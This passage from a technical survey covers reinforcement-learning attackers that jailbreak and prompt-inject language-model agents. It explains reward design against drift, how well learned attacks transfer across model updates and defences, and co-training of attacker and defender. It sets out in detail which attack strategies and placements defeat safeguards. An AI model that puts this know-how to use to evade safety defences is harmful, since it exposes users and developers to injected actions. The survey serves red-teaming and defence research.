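A large KL divergence shows that the policy has changed, but not whether the change did any harm. Suppose training keeps one part of the starting model's output and discards the rest, without changing the proportions within the part it keeps. If that part made up a share s of the original output, then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = −ln s

A policy that keeps only one strategy, which the starting model used 10% of the time, has a divergence of just 2.3. A policy that keeps a thousand fluent strategies, which together made up a billionth of the starting model's output, is far more varied, yet its divergence is 20.7, nine times as high.

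Total divergence can rise simply because attacks get longer, since it is summed over tokens. At an average of 0.1 per token, the total is 5 for an attack of 50 tokens and 20 for one of 200. Sudden jumps in divergence are also not a reliable sign that attacks are becoming less varied. In Tava's run with the lower learning rate, variety fell before any jump.

Theorists disagree about whether the KL penalty protects diversity at all. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the ideal policy under a KL penalty gives some probability to every option open to the starting model, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the penalised objective reduces diversity, whichever algorithm optimises it.

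The disagreement is largely about what counts as collapse. If the email attacker's two strategies, with success rates of 60% and 50%, start equally common, a penalty weight of 0.005 makes the ideal policy use the better one e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as often. The weaker strategy keeps some probability, as the proof requires, but will almost never appear in a sample. If both succeed equally often, the penalty preserves their starting ratio, so a strategy that began ten thousand times rarer than the other stays that rare. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to collapse to maximising expected reward, which a KL penalty opposes but does not remove, and only when carefully tuned. This is consistent with *PISmith*, where standard GRPO with a KL penalty still lost its entropy against a robust target before it had found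 effective attacks.

### Losing the goal during a conversation

A multi-turn attacker has to approach its goal indirectly without abandoning it. Feng and colleagues use "intent drift" for a conversation that moves from the original harmful request to harmless, irrelevant or incoherent topics. In their example, a conversation starts with how to break into someone's computer and ends with the ethics of hacking. A small change of topic can help an attack by making the target less likely to refuse, but the attack fails if the attacker never returns to the original request, even if the target answers every question.

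When Feng and colleagues rewarded an attacker solely for replies without refusals, it learned to ask harmless questions. The target refused none of them, so a judge that checked only for refusals would have given the attacker a perfect score, even though no attack succeeded. Keeping the attacker close to its starting model would not have prevented this, because an ordinary assistant model readily writes harmless questions.

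Their own reward ties the final answer to the original request:

reward = ½ × alignment × (risk + detail)

All three scores lie between 0 and 1. Alignment measures how well the answer matches the request, risk how harmful it is, and detail how specific it is. An answer with a risk of 0.8 and a detail of 0.9 earns 0.85 if its alignment is 1, but only 0.17 if its alignment is 0.2. When the alignment score was removed, a smaller share of replies were refusals, but fewer answers matched the request, and average success on three targets fell from 67.5% to 50.4%.

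He et al. describe a related failure, "harmfulness drift", in which the attacker's messages are too harmless late in the conversation. They used a separate model to label each message safe, controversial or unsafe. Successful conversations usually began with safe messages and became more harmful, while failed ones often became openly harmful too early or stayed harmless too long. Intent drift concerns a message's subject rather than how harmful it is, so an attacker could stay on the subject but ask only harmless questions, or ask for something harmful other than its assigned goal. The two kinds of drift often occur together, because a refusal or safety warning can lead the attacker to a question that is both safer and off the subject.

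A safe message late in the conversation is not always a mistake. In successful five-turn conversations, the final message was safe 6% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B and 20% of the time against gpt-oss-20b. He and colleagues allow for this in TRACE with a penalty on messages in failed conversations:

penalty = max(0, Σ q² − q(label))

Here q is the share of each of the three labels at the same turn in successful conversations. The penalty for a safe final message is 0.60 against Qwen, where successful attacks almost never end with one, and 0.17 against gpt-oss. A second penalty applies when a message has unusually little in common with the original request.

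Adding these penalties raised the average success rate from 77.5% to 81.6%. With the full method, failed conversations also contained fewer safe messages in their late turns. These results support the idea that harmfulness drift causes some failures, but the penalties also discourage openly harmful messages at the start, which may account for part of the gain. The evidence that refusals cause the drift is indirect, because He and colleagues did not swap the target's refusals for other replies while keeping everything else the same.

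*TROJail* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the relevance of the target's replies by their similarity to the original request. This similarity rose steadily in successful conversations but not in failed ones. When He and colleagues measured the attacker's messages instead, they found no such steady rise in successful conversations, and they present this as a challenge to *TROJail*'s approach. Both findings can be true, since an attacker can ask increasingly indirect questions while the target's replies move closer to the original request.

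*TROJail* kept the KL penalty and added two rewards for intermediate turns. The refusal reward is zero if the target refuses the message and otherwise increases with the harmfulness of the reply. The relevance reward favours relevant replies, with more weight on later turns. Against Gemma-2-9B, the attacker succeeded within three attempts in 65.4% of cases with neither reward, 70.4% with the relevance reward alone, 75.5% with the refusal reward alone and 77.8% with both. The refusal reward avoids the flaw that produced harmless questions in Feng and colleagues' test, because a harmless reply also receives little reward.

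### Planning ahead or reacting to replies

The attackers in TROJail and TRACE read each reply before writing the next message, but the SEMA attacker writes all its messages in advance and sends them in order, however the target replies. Feng and colleagues chose SEMA's design partly because an attacker that reacts to replies has many more possible conversations to explore, and partly because a mild deflection early on can lead such an attacker away from its harmful goal.

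Their results do not show which design is better. On one set of requests, SEMA averaged 80.1% across three targets, twice the 39.9% of Crescendo, the best reactive method they tested. But Crescendo is untrained, and it wrote its messages in conversation with GPT-4.1-mini, so on the other two targets it was following up replies that those models had not given. On a different set of requests, SEMA and Crescendo tied at 15.1% against gpt-oss-20b under the strictest of three judges. SEMA's lead over the reactive TROJail in Song and colleagues' comparison may also have causes other than planning.

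A reactive attacker is more exposed than a planned one to changes in the target's replies, because it uses them to write its next message. Suppose a target starts adding a safety reminder to every answer but doesn't refuse more often. If each reminder has a 10% chance of drawing the attacker off the subject, and there are four replies before its last message, the attacker stays on the subject in 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of conversations. A planned attacker would send the same messages as before. The reminders could still affect its results, but only by changing the target's later answers, since the target's context includes its own earlier replies.

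A reactive attacker is more exposed to drift than a planned one, but it can recover from a refusal. A planned attacker cannot rephrase a question that the target refuses, even when the rest of the plan depends on it. How much the ability to recover helps depends on the target. In He and colleagues' experiments, attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover from a refusal in the first two turns, but attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely did.

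### Telling drift from narrowing and overfitting

These failures often occur together, but the email assistant shows how each could occur alone. Suppose the starting model disguises half its messages as entries in a to-do list, and training raises that share to 100%. The attacker's messages have become less varied, but its divergence from the starting model is only 0.69, it still tries to get the label applied, and the disguise may work just as well on other assistants.

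An overfitted attacker, by contrast, might keep a dozen strategies, written in ordinary prose and aimed at the label, but add a common polite phrase that works only on the training assistant. Its success rate would then rise only on that assistant.

An attacker that had drifted from its starting model might write many kinds of message in the clipped style of a server log, which the starting model almost never used, and get every assistant to apply the label. An attacker that could send follow-up messages might instead drift from its goal as it read the assistant's replies, and end up asking varied, ordinary questions about newsletters. It would fail on every assistant, so testing it on a second one would reveal no target gap. The attacker with the server-log style is the only one of the four with nothing wrong with it, but it would probably have the largest KL divergence.

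## What happens when the target is updated or reconfigured

The target stays fixed only while the attacker trains. Afterwards, the developer of the email assistant may replace the model, add a filter or connect a new tool, and the attacker's old success rate may no longer apply.

### What can change

| Change | Example in the email assistant | Possible effect on a learned attack |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A newer model replaces the old one | Old quirks disappear and new ones appear |
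| Safety training | The developer fine-tunes the model to ignore instructions in emails | Familiar attacks fail, perhaps only in their familiar form |
| Reasoning effort | The model thinks for longer before it acts | The model has more chance to notice that an instruction came from a stranger |
| Instructions | The developer repeats the owner's request after each email | The injected instruction is no longer the last one the model reads |
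| Tools | The labelling tool asks the owner to confirm | The attack persuades the model but changes nothing |
| Filters | A classifier screens incoming mail | Some attacks never reach the model |
| Retrieved content | A new search method selects the emails | The model never opens the malicious email, or reads it among different ones |

One update often combines several of these changes. OpenAI's December 2025 update to Atlas included a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it. The company also uses the attacks it discovers to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the model. If an old attack fails after such an update, the failure alone does not show which change stopped it.

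### Replaying, sampling and training further

An attacker can use a learned attack in three ways after the target changes. Replaying means sending the old text again. Sampling means having the old attacker policy write new attacks, with its weights unchanged. Further training means continuing reinforcement learning from the old policy against the new target.

Replaying an attack requires only a stored copy of its text, while sampling a new one requires the attacker model. The attacker can adjust to any change that appears in its input. For example, the email attacker can respond to a new kind of request, but not to a new model version that its input does not mention. Further training can adapt the attacker to both kinds of change, but it takes many attempts against the new target.

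The transfer ratio measures how much of an attacker's success survives:

transfer ratio = ASR on the new target / ASR on the old target

In the running example, the attacks truly succeeded 80% of the time on the training assistant and 50% of the time on the deployed one, a ratio of 0.63. A ratio above 1 means the attacks work better on the new target. The ratio, like the target gap, makes sense only if both rates cover the same tasks and the same number of attempts. If independent single attempts succeed 60% of the time before an update and 30% after it, the ratio is 0.5 for one attempt but 0.97 for ten, because at least one of ten attempts almost always succeeds on either version.

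The ratio also depends on which attacks the tester keeps. Suppose 80 of an attacker's 100 messages worked on the old assistant, 50 work on the new one, and 44 work on both. Replaying all 100 gives a ratio of 50/80, or 0.63. Replaying only the 80 that used to work gives 44/80, or 0.55, and misses the six messages that exploit a weakness the update introduced. If nobody filters the attacks and the tasks stay the same, replaying old attacks and sampling new ones have the same expected success rate at one attempt.

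### Adding a defence or more reasoning

In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the defences and reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b separately. They used Wen and colleagues' method to train attackers against three versions of the model: one undefended, one fine-tuned with SecAlign to resist injections, and one with their own defence, Heads of Security (HoS). HoS acts on the model's attention heads, the components that control how much each part of the input influences the next word. It marks text as trusted or untrusted and gives each head learned multipliers for the two kinds. If a head divides its attention equally between the owner's request and an email, a multiplier of 0.1 on the email alone cuts the email's share from 50% to 9%.

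The table shows success rates on 100 held-out goals. An attack succeeded if the target's first tool call named the attacker's chosen tool.

| Attacker trained against | No defence, low effort | No defence, medium | SecAlign, low | SecAlign, medium | HoS, low | HoS, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, low effort | 98% | 47% | 1% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| SecAlign, low effort | 99% | 97% | 82% | 66% | 26% | 9% |
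| HoS, low effort | 99% | 82% | 25% | 11% | 36% | 4% |
| No defence, medium effort | 98% | 95% | 15% | 27% | 13% | 5% |
| SecAlign, medium effort | 100% | 97% | 74% | 85% | 27% | 10% |
| HoS, medium effort | 97% | 89% | 39% | 46% | 8% | 3% |

The attacker trained on the undefended model at low effort lost about half its success when the effort rose to medium, a transfer ratio of 0.48. When the effort stayed low and a defence was added, the ratio was 0.01 for SecAlign and 0.11 for HoS. An attacker trained against the SecAlign version succeeded 82% of the time at the same low effort, so a developer who tested SecAlign only with the first attacker would have wrongly concluded that the defence worked almost perfectly.

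Some of the difference between 1% and 82% may come from the second, easier target that each attacker also trained against. This was Llama-3.1-8B for the attacker in the first row and gpt-oss-20b for all the others. The falls from 98% to 47% and 1% are not affected, since those compare a single attacker's results. In a parallel experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, every attacker had the same second target and the pattern was similar. The attacker trained without a defence fell from 99% to 4% when SecAlign was added, a ratio of 0.04, while the attacker trained against SecAlign reached 82%.

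Attackers transferred much better in the other direction. Both attackers trained against SecAlign succeeded at least 97% of the time on the undefended gpt-oss-20b, at either effort level. An attacker that has broken a defended system may therefore work just as well if the developer later removes the defence, for example because it interferes with ordinary work.

More reasoning did not always reduce success. When the reasoning effort rose to medium, the success rate of the attacker trained against SecAlign at low effort fell from 82% to 66%. But the one trained at medium effort fell from 85% to 74% when the effort dropped to low. Each did best at the effort it had trained on, which suggests that an attacker can overfit to a setting as well as to a model. However, each result comes from a single training run, and runs can vary widely. Two SecAlign attackers trained on Llama-3.3-70B ended with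 training success rates of 54% and 87%.

No attacker succeeded more than 10% of the time against HoS at medium effort. At low effort the highest success rate was 36%, so a developer who reduced the effort to save money would also weaken the defence. The attacker trained against HoS at medium effort succeeded only 3% of the time during training, so it may have had too few successes to learn from. An attack with access to the model's weights did reach a 50% success rate against HoS, using about three times the computation that the other versions required.

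The effect of reasoning effort also varies between models. When Shilov and colleagues replayed attacks from their low-effort attackers on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the SecAlign attacker's success rate rose from 59% at low effort to 91% at medium. On Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the success rate of the same attacks fell from 28% to zero. Yin and colleagues found little effect for the attacker they had trained up to GPT-5.6-Terra. Its single-attempt success rate on Terra was 19.4% at low effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high, which gives transfer ratios relative to medium of 1.06 for low effort and 0.96 for high.

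### Replaying old attacks on a new version

The most systematic evidence on replaying attacks across model versions comes from an evolutionary search, which does not train an attacker model. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, studied four generations of Google's open Gemma models. The search varied each jailbreak's strategy, text encoding and harmful request, and kept the best-scoring attack for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm. Mitra ran the search three times on each generation, then replayed the attacks it kept on the other three generations.

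The attacks succeeded 12.3% to 33.7% of the time on the generation used in the search, but only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time on the others. Attacks developed on Gemma 3 fell from 33.7% to 2.4% on Gemma 4. For three of the generations, Mitra's figures allow a comparison with the same kind of harmful requests sent without any search. On Gemma 3, these plain requests succeeded 11.3% of the time, while attacks replayed from other generations succeeded only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time. The replayed attacks were no better than plain requests, although the comparison is rough because the collections had to include encodings that a model may fail to read.

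An updated model can resist old attacks and still be more vulnerable to new ones. Attacks developed on Gemma 2 had a transfer ratio of at most 0.35 on Gemma 3, which would have looked like a large improvement to a developer who only replayed them. But a new search succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3, compared with 19.0% on Gemma 2. Developers therefore need to run a new search, as well as replay old attacks, to tell whether an update made the model safer.

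The definition of success changed the result even more. The first version of the study counted every response that was not a refusal. By that measure, Gemma 2 failed to refuse 45.5% of the attacks developed on it, and Gemma 3 failed to refuse 44% to 46% of the attacks replayed from other generations, so the ratio of replayed to original success was close to 1. The second version also required the response to be harmful, and the ratio fell to between 0.24 and 0.35 because most of the replayed attacks had produced harmless answers.

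Judge error can also make transfer look worse than it is. The search kept attacks with high scores, so it would have kept some that the judge had wrongly accepted. This raises the apparent success rate on the old target but gives no similar advantage on the new one. When Mitra used a larger model to recheck 46 "harmful" verdicts, the larger model agreed with 34. The comparison is also uncertain because the three runs on Gemma 2 ranged from 9.7% to 30.6%, and because the later models were larger and could process images, so the generations differed in more than their safety training.

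Other studies found that old attacks remained more effective, though they measured this less carefully. *REPRO* (2026), another evolutionary method, produced attacks for Grok-2 that often worked on later Grok versions with minimal adaptation, but the paper gives no transfer rates. In its evaluation of Muse Spark 1.1, Meta reused jailbreaks optimised against early versions of the model. They still raised the attack success rate on the released version, but Meta does not report how well they worked on the early versions, so the two results cannot be compared.

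Attacks that people wrote in a public competition against an email assistant also sometimes worked on models the competition had not used. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports that the unaltered attacks succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-5 mini and 22% of the time on GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. Standard agent benchmarks had recorded attack success rates of at most 0.2% for GPT-5. Old attacks that skilled people adapted to a real defence may therefore be a harder test of a new model than a benchmark's fixed templates.

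How well replayed attacks work after an update can also depend on settings other than the model version. At low effort, Shilov and colleagues' three low-effort attackers succeeded 59% to 69% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 28% to 45% of the time on version 3.5, or 0.47 to 0.65 times as often. At medium effort, the same attacks succeeded at least 72% of the time on the older version and never on the newer one.

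### Sampling from the old attacker

Yin and colleagues tested an attacker policy on a new version of its training target. They took the attacker trained up to GPT-5.6-Terra, trained it further against Muse-Spark-1.2, and then tested it on Muse-Spark-1.3 without more training. Meta had released the new version in September 2026 and reported that it resisted prompt injections better. The earlier Terra attacker is a useful comparison because it had never trained on either version.

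| Attacker | Measure | Muse-Spark-1.2 | Muse-Spark-1.3 | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Muse-Spark-1.2 | ASR@1 | 61.9% | 45.4% | 0.73 |
| Trained on Muse-Spark-1.2 | ASR@10 | 82.3% | 73.9% | 0.90 |
| Terra attacker | ASR@1 | 14.2% | 6.7% | 0.47 |
| Terra attacker | ASR@10 | 35.5% | 22.0% | 0.62 |

The Muse attacker lost a smaller share of its success than the Terra attacker, so much of what it learned must also apply to version 1.3. If it had mostly learned quirks of version 1.2, it should have lost a larger share. Some of the gap between the two attackers comes from their different starting points. The gap is much smaller when measured by the odds of success (successes divided by failures), which fell 49% for the Muse attacker and 57% for the Terra attacker.

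An update can affect some tasks far more than others. The Terra attacker had also trained on GPT-5.6-Luna, so its results there can be compared with those on GPT-6-Luna, the next-generation model of the same name. The attacker's overall single-attempt success rate fell from 69.6% to 21.4%, a ratio of 0.31. On GitHub tasks, the only kind used in training, it fell from 80.3% to 48.2%, a ratio of 0.60. The ratio was 0.19 on daily-life tasks and 0.05 on shopping tasks, where success fell from 51.8% to 2.4%. A developer who retested only the shopping tasks would have concluded that the attacker no longer worked.

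The ratios in this table use the Terra attacker's results on Terra as the old ASR for the six models it had never trained on. The last row adds GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in the GPT-5.6 family, which Yin and colleagues tested separately.

| New target | ASR@1 | Transfer ratio | ASR@10 | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 3.90 | 95.4% | 2.12 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with the SecOPD defence | 49.0% | 2.68 | 87.1% | 1.94 |
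| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 1.17 | 47.3% | 1.05 |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2% | 0.78 | 35.5% | 0.79 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 0.42 | 22.3% | 0.50 |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6% | 0.36 | 21.8% | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2.9% | 0.16 | 7.3% | 0.16 |

Before training, the same attacker model broke none of the test cases within ten attempts on five of the first six models, and 0.2% on Muse-Spark-1.2, so even a ratio of 0.36 is a large gain from training on other models. The ratio depends heavily on the old target, and can be high simply because that target was hard to attack. For GPT-6-Luna, it is 1.17 when compared with Terra but 0.31 when compared with GPT-5.6-Luna, although the attacker and its success rate on GPT-6-Luna are the same in both cases.

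A new version of a model can be less robust than the one before it. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared Claude models using attack methods that did not involve training an attacker. Across the two types of attack tried on all the models, 2.72% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5 and 8.19% against the newer Fable 5.1. The gap was wider for a one-shot persuasion attack that received no feedback from the target, with success rates of 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. An attacker that rarely succeeds before an update may therefore succeed more often afterwards, even if the attacker itself has not changed.

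### Training the old attacker further

Yin and colleagues' results on Muse-Spark-1.2 show how much sampling alone can underestimate an attacker. Further training raised the Terra attacker's single-attempt success rate there from 14.2% to 61.9%. The transfer ratio, measured against the attacker's earlier results on Terra, rose from 0.78 to 3.38 for single attempts and from 0.79 to 1.83 for ten attempts.

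The further training used only GitHub tasks, but success also rose from 14.4% to 57.3% on daily-life tasks and from 5.1% to 45.1% on shopping tasks, so the attacker had learned something about the model that was not specific to GitHub tasks. Much of this carried over to version 1.3, where the attacker succeeded about seven times as often as the Terra attacker in single attempts.

If the attacker is trained further after the update, the ratio measures how effective an attacker can become by starting from the old one, rather than how well the old attacks survive. This depends on the number of new attempts as well as the target's robustness, so a fair comparison between two updates would allow the same number of attempts against each. Yin and colleagues did not train further against version 1.3, so their results don't show how much of the success lost in that update an attacker could recover.

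The three uses correspond to different adversaries. An outsider who finds an old attack online can replay it, and one who obtains the attacker model can sample from it. Further training requires repeated access to the new system or a close copy. A low ratio on replay provides little reassurance to a developer whose main concern is a persistent adversary.

### New instructions, tools and content

Few experiments have varied a pipeline's instructions, tools or retrieved content while keeping its model the same, and fewer still have used learned attacks. The closest test is by Yin and colleagues, who trained an attacker on the AgentDyn benchmark and then tested it on AgentDojo, which has different tasks, tools and content. The target model stayed the same, and the attacker wrote new attacks for the new tasks.

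| Attacker and target | Measure | AgentDyn | AgentDojo | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | ASR@1 | 66.3% | 41.7% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | ASR@10 | 87.5% | 72.5% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | ASR@1 | 18.3% | 10.4% | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | ASR@10 | 45.0% | 29.9% | 0.66 |

Both attackers kept more than half of their success on average, but results varied widely between types of task. The Terra attacker succeeded in 57.1% of single attempts on tasks involving the messaging service Slack and in 3.4% of those on office tasks. The benchmarks may also differ in difficulty, so the ratios do not isolate the effect of new tools or content.

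Fixed attack text seems to work less well when it is replayed in a new context. Chen and colleagues attach a learned suffix to a plain statement of the injected goal, so the same suffix can be reused with other goals. When they reused suffixes that had worked on banking tasks, they had a 10% success rate against GPT-5-nano on eight mixed pairs of user task and injected goal. If we count the original attacks as fully successful, the ratio of new to original success is about 0.1, even though the model had not changed.

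The same method's results varied widely on Gemini-2.5-Flash. Suffixes learned on GPT-5-nano succeeded 1.7% of the time across 16 banking tasks with one injected goal, but 55.8% of the time on the eight mixed pairs. On the mixed pairs, the agent completed only 6.7% of the users' own tasks, compared with 50% without an attack, so a user would probably notice that something had gone wrong even if the injected action succeeded.

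Changing the target's instructions can weaken one attack while leaving a similar one effective. When Shilov and colleagues added a reminder of the user's task after the untrusted text, the success rate of a simple fixed injection fell from 46% to 10% on Llama-3.3-70B. A more forceful fixed injection still succeeded 59% of the time with the reminder in place. Neither injection was learned, so the experiment does not show how quickly a trained attacker could find wording that overcomes the reminder.

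A change can also reduce attack success by breaking the agent. In one prompt format, the SecAlign version of Llama-3.3-70B followed none of 100 injections, but 91 of its outputs were invalid, mostly because it repeated the previous tool call instead of taking the next step. With the model's own tool-calling format, it followed 5% of injections. A developer who measures the transfer ratio after a change should also check that the agent still does its ordinary work.

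Tools and permissions can stop an attack without making the model harder to persuade. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, which stopped the attacks because the benchmark expected immediate action. Some agents commit to a sequence of actions before they read any untrusted text, so a malicious email cannot add a step to the plan, although it could still put false information into a summary.

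Where text enters a system can matter more than how it is worded. *GitInject* (2026) tested fixed injections against an AI assistant for software development. Ten paraphrases of each of two attacks all worked when placed in a configuration file that the assistant reads for instructions, and all failed when placed in the description of a proposed code change. This test covered only one model and one workflow, but the result suggests that moving text from a trusted file to an untrusted one could defeat an attacker whatever wording it has learned.

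Retrieval adds another condition, because a malicious document has no effect if the system never selects it. For an attack that depends on one document,

ASR = probability of retrieval × success rate once retrieved

If a new search method reduces the probability of retrieving a malicious document from 90% to 30%, the transfer ratio is 0.33 even though the model is just as vulnerable as before. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) optimised malicious documents so that embedding-based search would find them, but the documents did not transfer reliably when the new embedding model had a different architecture. The study did not test systems that combine several search methods or rerank the results. An update that adds either feature could also block an attack before the model reads it.

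Attacks developed in a simulation can also work on a real product. OpenAI's GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine and then achieved all three of its goals on the real one. The simulation closely matched the deployed system, so the result is little evidence of what would happen if the developer later changed the machine's instructions or tools.

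## Training against a defender that also learns

In most of the experiments so far, the target changed only after the attacker had finished training. In co-training, the defender learns during the run, so an attack stops earning reward once the defender can resist it.

Take the two strategies that worked on the email assistant 60% and 50% of the time, where the reward favoured using only the better one. Suppose the developer now trains the assistant on the attacker's successful messages, and the better strategy's success rate falls to 20%. If the attacker uses that strategy with probability q, its expected reward becomes

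0.2q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 − 0.3q

which is highest when q is 0. The reward now favours the strategy that training had been removing.

The attacker can follow this change only if it still samples the other strategy after narrowing. If the assistant learned to recognise only the old strategy's wording, the attacker may find it easier to reword that strategy than to switch.

### Retraining the target in stages

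*Active Attacks* avoids the first problem by restarting the attacker. The experimenters train the attacker against a fixed model, then fine-tune that model to refuse the successful prompts collected so far, reset the attacker to its starting weights and begin again. After the last round, a new attacker learns to imitate the prompts from all the rounds. The variety of the prompts levelled off after five rounds, and retraining the target added only 1 hour 18 minutes to about 22.5 hours of attacker training.

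The researchers compared this with a GFlowNet attacker trained against a fixed target. They fine-tuned one copy of the target on each method's prompts, then attacked each copy with the other method's prompts. The prompts from Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time, and those from the ordinary GFlowNet 0.07%. *Active Attacks* presents this as a gain of more than 400 times, but the two figures come from different defenders as well as different attackers, so the ratio combines better attacks with better defensive training. The gap still suggests that the staged method found nearly all the attacks the ordinary one did, and many more. The attacker had 1.5 billion parameters and the targets it trained against had at most 7 billion, so the size of the benefit on frontier models is uncertain.

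### A game with a conditional guarantee

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) update the attacker and the defender at every step. Their method, Self-RedTeam, uses a single language model for both roles. The attacker rewrites a prompt from a dataset, the defender answers it, and a judge scores the exchange. Half of the prompts are harmless, and the attacker also wins if the defender refuses one of those, so the defender cannot succeed by refusing everything.

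Their theorem concerns a simplified version of this game. The score r is −1 for an unsafe answer and between 0 and 1 for a safe one, and a plain refusal scores 0. The attacker policy π_A tries to lower the score and the defender policy π_D tries to raise it:

min over π_A, max over π_D of E[ r(attack, answer) ]

The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own policy. The theorem is that the defender answers every possible prompt safely at such an equilibrium.

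To prove this, suppose that at equilibrium some prompt led to an unsafe answer. An attacker that always sent this prompt would bring the average score down to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the score at equilibrium is also −1. But the defender could then raise it to 0 or more by refusing everything, which contradicts the assumption that neither side could improve.

This argument assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt. If the defender samples its answers, the argument shows only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0. For example, if safe answers score 0.25 and unsafe answers score −1, a defender could answer unsafely 20% of the time and still average 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.

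The guarantee also depends on training reaching an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues state that the theorem does not ensure this. The rewards they trained with include extra terms for correct format and for preserving the original prompt's intent. They interpret these terms as limits on the policies each side may use, so the guarantee covers only attackers within those limits. The defender learned to answer its own attacker safely almost every time, but the 14-billion-parameter version still gave harmful answers to 37% of the adversarial prompts in the WildJailbreak benchmark, down from 74% before training. With a correct judge, a defender at equilibrium would have given no harmful answers. A multi-turn attack still succeeded in 66% of cases, down from 76%, though the theorem would not have covered it because the game has only one exchange.

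The judge must also be accurate, because the theorem counts an answer as safe when the judge scores it as safe. If the judge misses some kind of harm, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it and the defender gets no penalty for producing it, so the game can settle with that weakness intact. Liu and colleagues checked whether their defenders had merely learned to score well with the training judge. The defenders also improved under judges not used in training and on benchmarks with predefined labels, so one judge's errors are unlikely to explain the gains, though errors shared by the judges still could.

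Finally, the proof assumes the attacker can send any text. The trained attacker rewrites prompts from a dataset, is subject to a KL penalty, and learns only from texts it samples. If a weakness requires a text that the attacker writes once in a billion attempts, neither side is likely to learn about it.

### Variety in self-play

Even if training doesn't reach an equilibrium, a defender that keeps learning can push the attacker to try more varied attacks. Self-RedTeam's attacks were 17.8% more diverse, measured with embeddings, than those of an attacker trained against a static defender. When GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 tactics, the static-defender attacker used one tactic 86.3% of the time, while no tactic made up more than 30% of Self-RedTeam's attacks.

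The benefit of self-play may not come only from training against a changing defender, because the attacker's weights also learned to defend. The benefit looks weaker when the attacker and defender are separate models. Tava found that a learning defender delayed narrowing but did not prevent it.

Self-play also improved the defender, which gave harmful answers to 37% of the same WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 51% for the comparison model trained on a static set of attacks. Generating new attacks made reinforcement learning take 44% to 48% longer.

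### Cycling and forgetting

Joint training can also cycle. Suppose that when the email assistant learns to resist one of two attack strategies, it loses its resistance to the other. The strategy it last trained against works 10% of the time, and the other works 70% of the time. The attacker switches to the other strategy, the assistant retrains, and the first strategy works again. Each round of defensive training cuts the attacker's success rate from 70% to 10%, which looks like progress, but the assistant never gets safer overall. At equilibrium, both sides would choose between the two strategies at random, and attacks would succeed 40% of the time. Two learners that respond only to each other's latest move may never reach that equilibrium.

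Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, propose a measure of this forgetting. They take the attacks that succeeded at an earlier time t₀ and calculate

F(t₀, t) = average of (success rate at t − success rate at t₀)

so a positive value means that the defender has become more vulnerable to them. However, the measure can miss a cycle. If an attack works 80% of the time in round 1, 5% in round 5 and 70% in round 10, then F(1, 10) is −10 points, although the defender has lost almost all the resistance it had gained by round 5. Comparing the current rate with the lowest rate since t₀ would reveal the loss.

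The usual remedy is to keep training the defender on old attacks, as *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also does. DACE stores each successful attack with a count of its successes, s, and failures, f, and estimates the probability that it still works as

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

A new attack in DACE starts with one success and an estimated success probability of 0.67. At the start of every round, its counts of successes and refusals both shrink by 10%, so that old results matter less as the defender changes. DACE then draws a random value for each attack from the range of probabilities consistent with its counts and replays the attacks with the highest draws. This favours attacks that are probably still dangerous but also rechecks some uncertain ones. If each replay adds one result, a refusal in the next round lowers the estimate to 0.49 and DACE keeps the attack. A second refusal a round later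 lowers it to 0.38, and DACE deletes the attack. If the defender later lost its resistance to a deleted attack, it could not train against that attack again until the attacker rediscovered it.

Testing every saved attacker against every saved defender is a more direct check. In DACE's run, no attacker succeeded more than 1.88% of the time against a defender from a later round, which is good evidence that the defender did not forget. The test doesn't show how much the archive contributed, because all the models in the comparison trained with it.

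### When a pair learns only about each other

The defender in a co-trained pair trains only on its partner's attacks, and the attacker learns only from that defender's responses, so either can look better or worse in training than it is against other opponents. On HarmBench requests, DACE's attackers succeeded at most 3.44% of the time against the defenders from their own rounds. AutoDAN-Turbo, which played no part in the training, succeeded 42.8% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter defender on the same benchmark, down from 75% before the defender was trained.

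Yu and colleagues also compared DACE's attacker with the one from *MAGIC* (2026), which trains two separate models in alternation. They tested both attackers on the final co-trained defenders and on four models that neither had trained against.

| Attacker | Success on its own defender | Average success on four other models |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 33.5% |
| MAGIC, 150 steps | 7.7% | 43.9% |
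| MAGIC, 300 steps | 3.8% | 14.3% |
| DACE, 150 steps | 4.5% | 63.5% |
| DACE, 300 steps | 5.3% | 67.7% |

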